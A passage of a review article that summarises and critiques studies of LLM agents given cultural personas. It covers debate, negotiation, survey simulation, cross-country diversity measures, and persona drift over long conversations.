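D(x, y) = √Σ(xₖ − yₖ)² / √ΣΔₖ²

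where Δₖ is the largest possible difference on question k. Averaged over all pairs and multiplied by 100, this gives a diversity score from 0 (identical answers) to 100 (opposite extremes on every question).

The most common answers of real people in the five countries scored 44.1 for diversity. When one model played all five agents, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of the 18 models, at 36.1. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28.4 and GPT-5.4 scored 25.1, so newer models did not reliably give more diverse answers. Random variation alone produced scores between 7 and 15, so the personas probably contributed less than the models' scores suggest. The human benchmark also has a weakness, because it counts two countries that split 51 to 49 and 49 to 51 on a yes-or-no question as complete opposites.

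Xu and colleagues then tried every way of assigning the 18 models to the five cultures, which gives 18⁵, or about 1.89 million, combinations. The most diverse combination scored only 1.65 points more than the best single model. When agents could see one another's answers, each came slightly closer to its own country's answers, but the group became less diverse, and further rounds did not reverse this. Diversity also affected decisions in a simulated public budget, where more diverse groups covered a broader range of priorities.

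However, variety in values doesn't necessarily make answers more accurate. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment*, Ki, Rudinger and colleagues (2025) tested accuracy on NormAd's etiquette stories, using all 21 pairs of seven open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and no cultural personas. Both models in a pair judged a story, commented on each other's judgment and then decided again. If they still disagreed, a larger model, Gemma 2 27B, made the final decision.

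Ki and colleagues also measured parity, which is a cultural group's accuracy divided by the accuracy for English-speaking countries. The table shows the average parity over eight groups of countries.

| Method | Accuracy | Parity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single small model, no rule in the prompt | 48.6% | 0.905 |
| Single small model, with the rule | 66.9% | 0.960 |
| The same, after reflecting on its own answer | 68.9% | 0.969 |
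| Debate between two small models, with the rule | 76.3% | 0.972 |
| Gemma 2 27B alone, with the rule | 79.2% | 0.964 |

Debate clearly improved on the small models, but the 27-billion-parameter judge usually did better answering alone, and only two of the 21 pairs beat it. A developer who can run the judge would usually get a more accurate answer, with less computation, by asking it directly.

Part of the gain came from the debate. Before the judge intervened, the debaters averaged about 71.7%, almost three points more than models that only reflected on their own answers. No model debated a copy of itself, so it is unclear whether this improvement came from the difference between the models or just from having a second opinion.

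It is also uncertain whether the gain came from better cultural knowledge. The prompt already contained the rule, and accuracy rose most on the stories where the rule was irrelevant and the correct answer was "neither". Debate may instead have made the models read more carefully.

The parity gain is small. If a model got 80% of the English-speaking countries' stories right, a rise in parity from 0.960 to 0.972 would lift the average across the eight groups from 76.8% to 77.8%. The best pair reached 0.994, but it was the highest of 21 pairs. Adding the rule to the prompt raised parity far more than debate did.

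### Five cultural personas on one model

In *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate*, Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) took the other approach and gave one model five cultural personas. The "Western" agent is a 29-year-old urban planner in Amsterdam, and the "East Asian" one is a 22-year-old computer science student from Guangzhou. The other three live in Nairobi, Amman and Chennai. Each persona also has a list of values, such as "filial piety" and "face-saving" for the student.

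The agents first answer a question separately. In the second round, each sees the others' answers and revises its own to find common ground. A summary model then combines the five revisions. Tan and colleagues tested this on everyday questions about food, festivals, etiquette, habits and traditions, 100 in English and 100 in Chinese. LLM judges labelled each answer as unbiased or leaning towards a particular culture. The table gives the percentage of GPT-4o's English answers that each judge called unbiased.

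| Judge | Direct answer | Cultural debate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 60.0 | 93.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 51.0 | 77.0 |
| GPT-5 | 73.0 | 88.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.0 | 54.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.0 | 11.0 |
| Mistral Large | 17.0 | 17.0 |
| GLM-4 9B | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30.0 | 21.0 |
| Average of the eight | 47.6 | 57.6 |
| Vote by judges with cultural personas | 69.0 | 86.0 |

The judges' ratings vary so much that the average is not very informative. After the debate, the share of answers rated unbiased ranged from 11% with Llama as the judge to 99% with GLM-4. Compared with direct answers, the share was clearly higher under four judges, almost unchanged under three, and lower under DeepSeek-R1. The gain was largest when GPT-4o judged its own answers, and excluding that judge reduces the average gain from 10 points to 6.6.

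Tan and colleagues noticed the disagreement and proposed the vote as a more reliable measure. But the judges are all GPT-4o with different cultural personas, so the same model wrote, debated and judged the answers. If GPT-4o is wrong about what counts as neutral, its five personas may well be wrong in the same way.

The voting rule also favours a verdict of "no bias". Each judge picks "no bias" or one of five types of bias, the most common label wins, and "no bias" wins any tie. With five judges, an answer that received two votes for "no bias", two for "Western" and one for "East Asian" would be labelled unbiased, although three judges saw a bias. The rule also applies to direct answers, so it doesn't create the gain by itself. But it could help answers from the debate more, because judges who object to an answer that mixes several cultures may disagree about which one it favours.

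There is other evidence that the method has an effect. The average score across judges rose for all three models that Tan and colleagues tested, in both languages. On 378 Arabic prompts from another benchmark, GPT-5 rated 96.8% of the debate's answers as unbiased, compared with 86.5% of direct answers. Chinese prompts, by contrast, mostly shifted the bias in direct answers from Western towards East Asian customs rather than removing it. Tan and colleagues ran each test only once, so it is unknown how much the scores would vary between runs.

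Both the personas and the instruction to find common ground seem to matter. With Qwen3 32B as the judge, the full method scored 80%, compared with 59% without the personas and 61% without the instruction. The drop without personas makes sense, since five agents that all start with toast will agree on toast. A third round of discussion lowered the score to 64%, so more debate isn't always better, even by this measure.

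### Is a neutral answer a better answer?

In the second round, agents are instructed to align with the others' examples, "seeking a general answer", and to maximise agreement. After the debate, GPT-4o's answer to the breakfast question was that people usually eat "a staple carbohydrate with a flavorful side" and a warm drink. This favours no region, but it is too general to be much help to someone deciding what to cook. A list of breakfasts from several countries would be more informative, and some of the debate's answers name dishes such as mansaf and ugali.

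Tan and colleagues argue that the answers remain informative because they contain more distinct content words per 100 characters than direct answers do (8.65 against 8.11). But shorter texts repeat fewer words, so they tend to score higher on this measure. It also doesn't measure whether the words are specific, like "rice porridge", or general, like "staple carbohydrate".

Answers score well on CultureBank for almost the opposite behaviour, matching a specific custom. The two tests are compatible if the aim depends on the user. CultureBank's questions name a culture, while the breakfast question doesn't. An assistant that doesn't know the user's culture could give several examples or ask where the user lives, but removing cultural detail usually makes the answer worse when the culture is known. Tan and colleagues say that neutrality may not be best for every task or user.

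Cultural variety may be more useful where there is no single correct answer. In *CuriousTogether*, Borah, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) assigned random countries to groups of agents running on six open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. This helped with writing stories and with social tasks, such as assigning roles to people without following gender stereotypes, but could hurt performance on reasoning tasks that require precision. Borah and colleagues treat the countries as a prompting device and don't claim that the agents represent real cultures.

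### Negotiating a compromise

Two agents can also search for a position that both cultures could accept, without removing their differences. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs*, fine-tuned agents to represent Iraq, the United States, Russia, Mexico, China, Denmark, Spain and Thailand. They turned World Values Survey answers into about 150,000 training examples and kept each country's proportions of different opinions, so each agent's training data included minority views.

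In a negotiation, each of two agents starts with a few guidelines on a topic, all with equal weight. An algorithm computes weights for both sides that form a Nash equilibrium. Each agent then proposes new guidelines and keeps the best one if it raises the agent's utility:

U = α × consistency + β × acceptance + γ × novelty

Each new guideline is scored on consistency, acceptance and novelty, weighted 5:5:2. Consistency is the guideline's similarity to the agent's original position, and acceptance is its similarity to the other side's current guidelines. Novelty is low if the agent is repeating itself. The negotiation stops when neither agent can find a better guideline. In one negotiation between agents assigned an English-speaking and an African-Islamic culture, both ended with "Respect Sovereignty" as their main guideline, with weights of 0.62 and 0.61.

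Zhang and colleagues compared negotiation with ordinary debate and with a simpler method in which each agent revises its answer to take account of the other culture. Acceptance averaged 83.9% with negotiation, 41.0% with debate and 38.9% with the simpler method. For the US–Thailand pair, debate moved towards the American position, while negotiation ended closer to the midpoint.

This acceptance score differs from the measure in the formula and is hard to interpret. It uses perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text a lower probability. The score compares the gap between the two agents' perplexities on each other's statements before and after the negotiation. As printed, the formula divides the final gap by the initial one, so a higher score would mean less agreement. The published figures are probably the reduction in the gap. Even then, a small gap doesn't prove that either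 agent accepts the other's position, because the gap is also zero when both perplexities are equally high.

The advantage was smaller on a second measure. Agents kept 56% of their original positions on ten basic values after negotiating, compared with 50% after either alternative. Vague wording may also raise the similarity scores, because a phrase like "Respect Sovereignty" can be close to both sides' positions without specifying what each would do in a particular dispute. Zhang and colleagues tested only seven of the 28 possible pairs of countries, and the method handles only two parties at a time.

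### Turning the dialogues into training data

Developers can also use conversations between cultural agents to train other models. CulturePark (Li, Teney and colleagues, 2024) generates fine-tuning data from conversations between agents with different nationalities, which avoids the cost of collecting large amounts of text from many cultures. Training on these conversations could also pass on the agents' faults. If debates drift towards American positions, as they did in the US–Thailand experiment, a model trained on them may learn the same drift.

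Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned agents on their own negotiations, treating each agent's initial position as the worse answer and its later position as the better one. The two agents' values moved closer together on the Inglehart–Welzel map, and both became more traditional. This might be useful for a model that has to mediate, but it would make a model that has to represent Denmark less accurate.

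Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *HiCAP*, adapted CulturePark's approach for a dialogue system based on Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters. Simulated agents with a culture, a personality and a role produced example conversations, and the system looked up the most relevant ones before each reply. Removing these examples reduced the variety of words by about 7% on CulturalPersonas and barely affected fluency. Most of the system's improvement over plain Phi-4 came from its other parts. The comparison measured only variety and fluency, not how faithful the replies were to a culture.

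## Do cultural personas resemble the people they stand for?

Simulated populations often come close to the average opinion of real ones, but the simulated people are usually too alike. The simulated differences between countries can also be far too large or almost absent. Suppose 60% of people in country A and 40% in country B agree that a dinner guest should accept a second helping. The table compares these figures with two simulations.

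| | Country A agrees | Country B agrees | Variance within each country |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real people | 60% | 40% | 0.24 |
| Exaggerated simulation | 95% | 5% | 0.05 |
| Uniform simulation | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |

The variance of answers to a yes-or-no question is p(1 − p), where p is the share of people who agree. It is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 0.25 when people split evenly. The exaggerated simulation caricatures the countries by widening the gap between them from 20 points to 90. It also flattens each country, because almost everyone in it now gives the same answer. The uniform simulation keeps plenty of disagreement within each country but removes the difference between countries.

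If the countries are the same size, overall agreement is 50% in every row, so it reveals none of these errors. A simulation can also get each country's percentage right but still give many individuals the wrong answer. If it chose at random which 60% of people in country A agreed, it would be correct for only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of them, whereas a simulation in which everyone there agreed would be correct for 60%. A model scored on individual answers therefore does best by giving everyone with the same description the most common answer. Across the two countries, that would produce 100% and 0% agreement, so flattening the variation within countries can caricature the difference between them.

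Researchers described both problems before they could measure them well. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, trace the idea of caricature to a 2023 paper by Cheng, Piccardi and Yang. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) studied flattening and found that models told to answer as members of an identity group made the group's members too similar.

### Differences between countries

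Chae and colleagues measure how far each country's answers lie from the average of all the countries, and compare the result with the same figure for real people:

CD = average of D(p, p̄) over all countries and questions

CDP = CD of the simulation / CD of the real people

Here p is one country's distribution of answers, p̄ is the average distribution across countries, and D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them, which runs from 0 to 1. The simulation flattens the differences between countries if the CDP is below 100% and exaggerates them if it is above 100%. In the dinner example, the exaggerated simulation would score about 2,800% and the uniform one 0%.

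CDP rises roughly with the square of the differences between countries, so a score of 400% means the simulated countries are about twice as far apart as the real ones. It also ignores the direction of those differences. If the real figures were 60% for country A and 40% for country B, a simulation that swapped them would still score a perfect 100%.

The experiment used six questions from the World Values Survey in six countries and a 50-item personality questionnaire in three. Four open models, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, each simulated 300 respondents per country using three kinds of persona. A country label gave only where the person was born and lives. For an expanded persona, a model assigned a one-line description to the country and turned it into a profile. An attribute profile combined traits, beliefs and habits from a fixed list. The table shows the results for the largest model,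 Qwen3.5-27B. The error is the average divergence between a simulated country and the real one.

| Persona | Values survey: error | Values survey: CDP | Personality: error | Personality: CDP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Country label | 0.247 | 439% | 0.343 | 501% |
| Expanded persona | 0.123 | 61% | 0.173 | 48% |
| Attribute profile | 0.085 | 27% | 0.140 | 31% |

Across all four models, CDP ranged from 184 to 501% with country labels, 44 to 99% with expanded personas and 14 to 59% with attribute profiles. Attribute profiles usually had the lowest error, but they flattened the differences between countries the most in all eight combinations of model and survey.

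A researcher who picks the method with the lowest error could easily pick one that has lost the differences between countries, because the real countries differ much less from one another than the models differ from any of them. Chae and colleagues replaced every country's human answers with the average across countries. This erased all the differences, but the resulting error was only 9% of the models' typical error on the values survey and 2% on the personality questionnaire.

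The flattening may come partly from how the attribute profiles were made. Their traits didn't depend on the country, so the simulated Kenyans and Germans had the same mix of personalities and beliefs. With the country label, by contrast, all 300 respondents in a country had the same description, and the model may have repeated the answer it associated most strongly with that country. All the prompts were in English.

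The wording of a question can move the same model from one error to the other. Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026), in *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, showed abstract art and inkblots to people and to two small models from 2024. Some prompts asked respondents what they saw, with the models playing a member of a group, and others asked what members of a group would see. A classifier then tried to identify the group from the words in each answer. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives the accuracy with GPT-4o mini as the classifier.

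| Who answered | Republican or Democrat: own view | Republican or Democrat: prediction | City or country: own view | City or country: prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 49.3% | 65.0% | 50.8% | 74.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.5% | 90.4% | 55.6% | 95.4% |

Zhao and colleagues tested social groups such as men and women or introverts and extroverts, not nationalities. People exaggerated group differences when they predicted what others would see, but the model exaggerated them far more. Its predictions also bore little relation to what members of the groups actually saw, and fine-tuning on people's answers didn't solve the problem, which the paper calls "stereotype hallucination". The pattern was weaker for introverts and extroverts, whom the models already distinguished when playing a character.

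### How training reduces variety within countries

Post-training is the set of further training stages that turn a language model into an assistant. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) tested how these stages affect the variety of simulated answers. Sixteen models or model versions answered six World Values Survey questions while playing real respondents from 12 countries, producing 10,000 answers in total. Each persona described the respondent's age, sex, religion, trust in others, civic involvement and position on the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map in about 60 words.

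Ziaei divides the standard deviation of the simulated answers by that of the real ones. A ratio of 1 means the simulated answers vary as much as the real ones. The exaggerated simulation in the dinner example would have a ratio of 0.44. The table follows one model through its training. The WEIRD countries (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) are Australia, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States. The non-WEIRD countries are Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria.

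| Version of the model | Correct answers | Spread, WEIRD | Spread, others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B before post-training | 50.3% | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After training on example answers | 51.2% | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After training on preferences | 49.7% | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Preference-trained version, tuned on the survey | 57.9% | 0.76 | 0.33 |

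Most of the loss of variety came in the first stage, when overall spread fell from 1.22 to 0.59 and accuracy barely changed. But some of the lost variety was probably noise, because the original model's answers were further from the respondents' real ones on average (1.12 scale points, against 0.93 after the first stage). The original model also received a different prompt format because it couldn't hold a chat. Neither point explains very well why the loss was so much greater outside the WEIRD countries.

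Tuning the model on the survey raised its accuracy but left the simulated Nigerians with only 11% of the real spread in answers. Britain had the highest ratio of simulated to real spread, at 0.87, but that figure is slightly too high because interviewers there didn't ask one of the six questions, whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife. The tuned model answered "never" to that question for all 1,544 respondents in the other countries, and GPT-4o also gave everyone the same answer. The real average in Kenya was 3.44 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). An assistant should reject wife-beating when it speaks for itself, but a simulation that does so for everyone hides an attitude that a social scientist may need to study.

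The accuracy scores are less impressive when compared with simple baselines. Predicting the most common answer to each question for everyone would be right 52.6% of the time, more often than every untuned model except GPT-4o (52.8%). Using each country's most common answer would raise this to 63.2%. The tuned model's 57.9% lies between the two, as one would expect if tuning mostly taught it which answers are common.

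A model that gives its single best guess for each person will inevitably lose some of the spread. Ziaei estimates that an ideal guesser that had only the persona would keep about 31% of the real spread on average. The tuned model kept more than this for the WEIRD countries but less for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya, so it missed some of the information in the personas from those three countries.

Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, hardly helped. It changed 3.7% of the tuned model's answers and raised the overall spread from 0.50 to 0.51. Ziaei rewarded a different model's answers according to how many real respondents had given them. The spread fell from 0.73 to 0.21, because a model maximizes that reward by always giving the most common answer.

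### One agent per person or one question about everyone

A researcher can simulate people one at a time or ask a model to estimate how a whole population would answer. Özkan (2026), in *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, compared the two methods using data on 2,414 people who took the World Values Survey in Turkey. In the first, 40 agents, each with the profile of a real respondent, separately chose how to react to a scenario. In the second, the model estimated what share of the population would choose each option. Over four scenarios with five repetitions each, the most popular option attracted 68.5% of the agents but only 35.8% of the population in the model's estimate.

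The agents gave the most similar answers when one option looked like the sensible answer, but they also agreed on matters of taste such as food. Without human answers to these scenarios, the comparison shows that the methods give different results, but not whether the broader estimate is correct.

For the survey questions, where human answers were available, asking for the whole distribution of answers increased the overlap with the human distribution by 7 to 10 percentage points in three model families. But the spread of answers rose too far, from about half the human value to between 1.26 and 1.37 times that value.

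A model can be right about a country without having worked out how its people would respond, as a test on a past Turkish election shows. The model's estimate of the whole vote misallocated no more than about 5% of votes, but the result was well known before the model's training ended, and Özkan concludes that the estimate came from memory. The separate agents gave 88.0% to the largest party, which had won 42.6%. In another check, an irrelevant change to the prompt moved the model's answers more than a relevant one did (1.49 points against 1.13 on a ten-point scale).

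Matching a survey didn't carry over well to actions either. When 60 agents with these profiles booked flights, 80% took the cheapest option, though comfort appealed more to agents with high incomes (32%) than to those with middle incomes (7%), as expected.

### Conversations between Wikipedia editors

In a conversation, agents can differ from people in tone and purpose as well as in opinion. Fucci, Bacciu and colleagues (2026), in *Wiki-Talkie*, collected discussions among Wikipedia editors in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. They gave four models the start of a real discussion and had them write the next comment in the role of the editor who wrote the original one. They withheld the models' names.

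The agents received one of five kinds of instruction:

- only that they were a Wikipedia editor
- a profile from the editor's own user page, with details such as gender, age and profession
- a summary of how the editor behaves in discussions
- the same summary with the reasons for each judgment
- between 5 and 20 of the editor's real comments

In every language, giving the agents real comments brought their wording closest to the editors' and produced the most realistic mix of requests, criticisms, references and other moves. The summary with reasons came second. Without the reasons, the summary usually made the mix of moves less realistic than giving the agents no information. Profiles made the wording less similar to the real comments, probably because the agents added personal details unrelated to the article.

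The comments also contained more text than the profiles, so Fucci and colleagues checked whether longer profiles did better. They didn't, which suggests that the kind of information matters more than the amount. A few comments can show how bluntly someone disagrees, but the model would have to infer that from a profile like "retired engineer from Lyon".

The agents were less confrontational than the editors under every kind of instruction. Their share of negative moves was 2 to 10 percentage points lower, and they rarely made very negative or very positive comments. They made more requests and promised more changes, while the editors more often reported something they had already done. A simulated community of these agents would probably settle disputes too easily.

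Differences between the five languages were small, but all five are European and have plenty of training text. The study also compared groups of comments, so an agent could produce a realistic mix and still misrepresent a particular editor.

### Games with human players

In the game Port of Mars, five settlers share a fragile base on Mars. Each round, players divide their time between maintaining the base and pursuing their own goals. Some cards, called "dirty", earn the player points but harm the base, and if the base fails, everyone loses. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments*, Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Flash, which Google has since replaced, play the game with four cultural personas. The personas describe views of society, not nationalities. An earlier study had used a questionnaire to sort its human players into the same four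 groups.

| Cultural group | Dirty cards used: agents | Dirty cards used: people | Time spent on the base: agents | Time spent on the base: people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hierarchical individualist | 15% | 14.3% | 13 | 51.4 |
| Egalitarian individualist | 13% | 14% | 17 | 52.5 |
| Hierarchical communitarian | 7% | 11.5% | 34 | 51.7 |
| Egalitarian communitarian | 4% | 8% | 32 | 47.5 |

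The four groups ranked in the same order for dirty-card use among the agents as among the people, which would happen by chance one time in 24. But the agents exaggerated the differences between groups, with a gap of 11 points between the highest and lowest, compared with about 6 for the people. The two individualist groups scored well among both agents and people, but the hierarchical communitarians scored lowest among the agents and tied for second among the people.

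The communitarian agents spent about twice as much time on the base as the individualist agents, while the human groups hardly differed. (The paper's results table and discussion include these human figures, but the caption lists them as unavailable.) The personas may explain much of the gap. The wording of one, "prioritise community welfare and collective responsibilities", is close to an instruction to maintain the base. The human communitarians had only answered a questionnaire, and nobody told them to act on their answers during the game.

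A larger experiment found a similar contrast without cultural personas. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) repeated a prisoner's dilemma that hundreds of people had played on a regular grid and on an irregular network, where some players had many more neighbours than others. Two cooperating neighbours earned 7 each, a defector earned 10 from a cooperator, and players otherwise earned nothing. Each player chose once per round and then saw what its neighbours had done.

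Of nine open models, Llama 4 came closest to the human level of cooperation on the grid. Cooperation among its agents also fell early and then levelled off, as it had among people. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues picked Llama 4 because of this match, so the similarity on the grid isn't independent evidence that it behaves like people. Stronger evidence is that its agents, like people, cooperated at about the same level on both networks.

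The agents were less realistic as individuals, varying less than people did on the grid. People there cooperated in 36.8% of rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 17.0 points between players. The agents averaged 29.1%, with a standard deviation of 6.9 points. This means that most people cooperated in roughly 20 to 54% of rounds, and most agents in roughly 22 to 36%. On the irregular network, the agents varied almost as much as the people (standard deviations of 14.8 and 15.8 points), perhaps because their positions in the network differed more.

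The agents also responded to their neighbours differently from people. On the grid, after an agent had cooperated, its chance of cooperating again differed from a person's by an average of 39 percentage points. After an agent had defected, cooperative neighbours had the opposite effect on it from the one they had on people. Replacing 20% of the agents with players that chose at random reduced the difference after cooperation to 25 points, but didn't make the agents respond to their neighbours as people do. Giving the agents a gender or describing them as students made no important difference.

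An average close to that of human players can be enough to forecast cooperation in the same game. It is much less useful for predicting the effects of a rule change, because those depend on how each player responds.

### Personas built from survey answers

In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) built personas from the answers of World Values Survey respondents in ten countries, including Ghana, Japan, Jordan and Sweden. They turned each person's answers on topics such as religion and authority into short descriptions of their values. Twelve models, including GPT-5.4, then answered other survey questions, such as how much confidence the person had in the police.

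For most combinations of model and country, describing a person's values brought the average answers closer to the real ones than giving a country label or demographic details did. The gains were largest for countries that the models otherwise represented poorly, such as Ghana. Adding the person's nationality made only a modest difference, presumably because the values already conveyed much of what the model would have inferred from it. Descriptions worked better than a list of the person's raw survey answers. Greco and colleagues, who also built personas from survey variables, report that the answers broadly track the patterns of human groups.

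The improvement concerns averages. The answers still varied much less than real ones, which is consistent with Ziaei's finding that personas containing values from the same map can leave a country with very little variety. Abels and colleagues therefore added a calibration step:

qₖ ∝ pₖ^(1/T) × exp(βrₖ)

where pₖ is the probability that the model gives to answer k, rₖ is that answer's number on the scale, and qₖ is the corrected probability. A T above 1 spreads the answers out. Used alone, it would also pull the average towards the middle of the scale, so β shifts the average back to where it was. If a simulated country clusters around 5 and 6 on a ten-point scale, calibration can move some answers to 3 or 8 without changing the average.

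Abels and colleagues chose T using human answers to all questions but one, then applied it to that one. Calibration brought the spread of simulated answers much closer to the human one. But it can't correct a wrong average. On a yes-or-no question, the average determines the whole distribution, so calibration would leave the exaggerated dinner simulation at 95% and 5%. It also can't determine which individuals should give the less common answers.

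Ziaei tried a cruder correction, taking about 5% of answers from a different model that had not been tuned on the survey. This raised the overall spread from 0.51 to 0.62 and brought the distributions slightly closer to the human ones, but lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. For Nigeria, the spread rose from 0.13 to 0.36.

### Matching a population and adding cultural detail

Another approach is to select personas that answer more like real people. Hu and colleagues had a model answer a personality questionnaire as the person described in each of their 160,000 biographies, and compared the results with a million human responses from 223 countries and regions. They kept the 70% of biographies whose answers were most underrepresented relative to the human data, then sampled 5,000 of these, favouring the ones closest to real respondents.

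On the same questionnaire, this set's error was 38 to 50% lower than the best existing persona collection's, depending on the model. On three other psychological questionnaires, which played no part in the selection, its error was 33% lower than the best existing collection's. Most of that 33% reduction came from the biographies themselves, because the full set already had a 29% lower error before any selection.

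The gains were smaller for particular regions. Hu and colleagues searched the selected set for personas resembling a target group and had a model adapt them to that group. For East Asia, North America and Western Europe, the Wasserstein distance from real answers to World Values Survey questions was only 4 to 8% lower than with the best rival set. A set of personas can match the world's population without matching each country, as in the dinner example, where all three rows match the combined total of 50%.

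Richer cultural prompts have had less consistent results. Ni and colleagues compared agents with people in Germany, Hong Kong and mainland China who had faced pointless bureaucratic delays or paperwork. The human data came from facial-expression software, used on 120 to 150 participants in each region. Basic agents received the scenario in English with no persona. The other agents had a detailed biography, individual Hofstede scores and a prompt in the language of the original experiment.

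The main score compares the three strongest emotions in the simulation with the three strongest in people. Each run scores 1 if all three match, 0.5 if two match and 0.2 if one matches, and the main score is the average over repeated runs.

| Model | Germany: basic | Germany: cultural | Mainland China: basic | Mainland China: cultural |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
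| GPT-5 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Gemini improved for Germany and got much worse for mainland China. In Hong Kong, people's emotions hardly changed when they met red tape, and the cultural prompt moved GPT-5 and Gemini closer to that pattern but GPT-4o and Qwen3-Max further away. The prompt changed the language, biography and cultural scores together, so the experiment can't show which helped or hurt. It also covered only one scenario, at a university, and facial expressions may not reveal everything a person feels. Even so, the software ranked fear among the three strongest emotions in mainland China, and none of the four models did.

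## Why do agents slip out of their assigned role?

An agent can play its part well for a few messages and then gradually stop, which researchers call persona drift. In an early test, *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama 2 70B drifted from its instructions within eight rounds of conversation. Newer models drift too. The instructions may lose influence as the conversation grows, the model may return to being the helpful assistant its developers trained, or it may start to copy its partner. Some evidence supports each of these causes, but experiments rarely separate them cleanly.

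### Measuring drift

Li and colleagues tested how well agents keep to their roles by having two copies of a chatbot talk to each other under different system prompts. One might have to sound very happy, for example, and the other to reply only in French. Asking an agent about its role during the conversation would remind it of the role, so they asked their test questions in a separate copy of the conversation, and the original continued without them. To test the French speaker at round five, they copied the conversation so far, replaced the partner's latest message with a fixed question about what to do in London as a tourist, and recorded the answer. A program then estimated how likely the answer was to be in French.

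Most personas are harder to check than that. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, compare an agent's later answers with the one it gave before the conversation began:

drift at turn t = 1 − cos(E(A₀), E(Aₜ))

A₀ is the first answer, Aₜ is the answer to the same question at turn t, and E turns each answer into a vector (a list of numbers), with similar vectors for texts with similar meanings. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

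Suppose we ask Keiko Mori's agent what worries her about the deal. She first answers that parts for the pumps may arrive late. If each vector had only two numbers (real ones have hundreds or thousands), this answer might be (0.8, 0.6). Ten turns later she says that the delivery dates still bother her, which gives (0.6, 0.8), so the drift from her first answer is 1 − (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.04. After 20 turns she says she hopes her guests will enjoy the meal, which is the supplier's concern, not hers. If that answer is (0, 1), the drift is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

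The score can also rise for a good reason, such as when the supplier has guaranteed a delivery date and a real buyer would stop worrying about it. And it can stay low when the agent has stopped acting on its persona, for example if Mori's agent always mentions late delivery when asked but never raises it with the supplier. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which models still described their persona correctly but showed it less and less in conversation.

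Leins and colleagues measured behaviour by having GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. After every four messages, four LLM judges rated the latest part of the conversation for 18 symptoms, each from 0 to 3. Without reminders, the average total fell from 27.5 to 7.6 over 28 messages. Some of this decline might be realistic, since a chat between friends moves on to other topics, and the experiment had no real students for comparison.

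### Do the instructions lose influence?

Before a model writes a token, each of its attention heads assigns weights to all the earlier tokens. These weights add up to 1, so the system prompt has to share that total with a growing amount of other text. Li and colleagues tracked the system prompt's share in one head of the smaller Llama 2 7B. The share stayed fairly level while the agent was writing and dropped sharply between turns. They note that this shows only that declining attention and drift occur together.

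A method called split-softmax artificially increases attention to the system prompt by changing the prompt's share of attention, π, to πᵏ, with k between 0 and 1. If k is 0.5, for example, a share of 4% becomes 20%. Agents then kept to their instructions better, so attention does affect drift. But extra attention might help even if a decline in attention didn't cause the drift.

Conversation length can't fully explain why agents slip out of role. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play fictional characters, such as the computer HAL 9000, for more than 100 rounds. No conversation filled more than about three-quarters of the model's context window. The characters' style, knowledge and consistency all declined, and did so faster when users asked for things like recipes and travel plans than when they interviewed the character. An interview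 keeps bringing up the persona, which may offset the system prompt's shrinking share of the text.

This could also explain why researchers disagree about whether drift levels off. According to Leins and colleagues, *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) found that agents' drift from a goal levelled off at a limited amount, whereas the simulated students were still losing symptoms at the end. In a conversation about a task, the partner's requests may keep reminding the agent of its goal.

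### Does the model return to its default character?

In the experiment with fictional characters, the models' personality scores moved from the character's towards those of the same model with no persona. Other behaviour also moved towards this baseline. At first, the models in character followed harmful requests more often than the baseline did, but the difference shrank over time. In the interviews, they also became better at following general instructions, so an agent can become more useful as it falls out of character.

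These results don't show that the assistant character pulls the model back to its baseline, which is how it behaves without a persona. The model would return to that baseline if the persona lost its influence for any reason.

*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) investigates an agent's sudden loss of its persona. In February 2026, a personal agent called Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, answered its user's greeting by referring to Paul as someone else. It had just received a series of "heartbeats", automated messages that prompt an agent to check for tasks. Repetition seemed the likely cause, but the agent did not lose its persona in any of 46 tests with the persona in the system prompt, including an exact replay of the incident.

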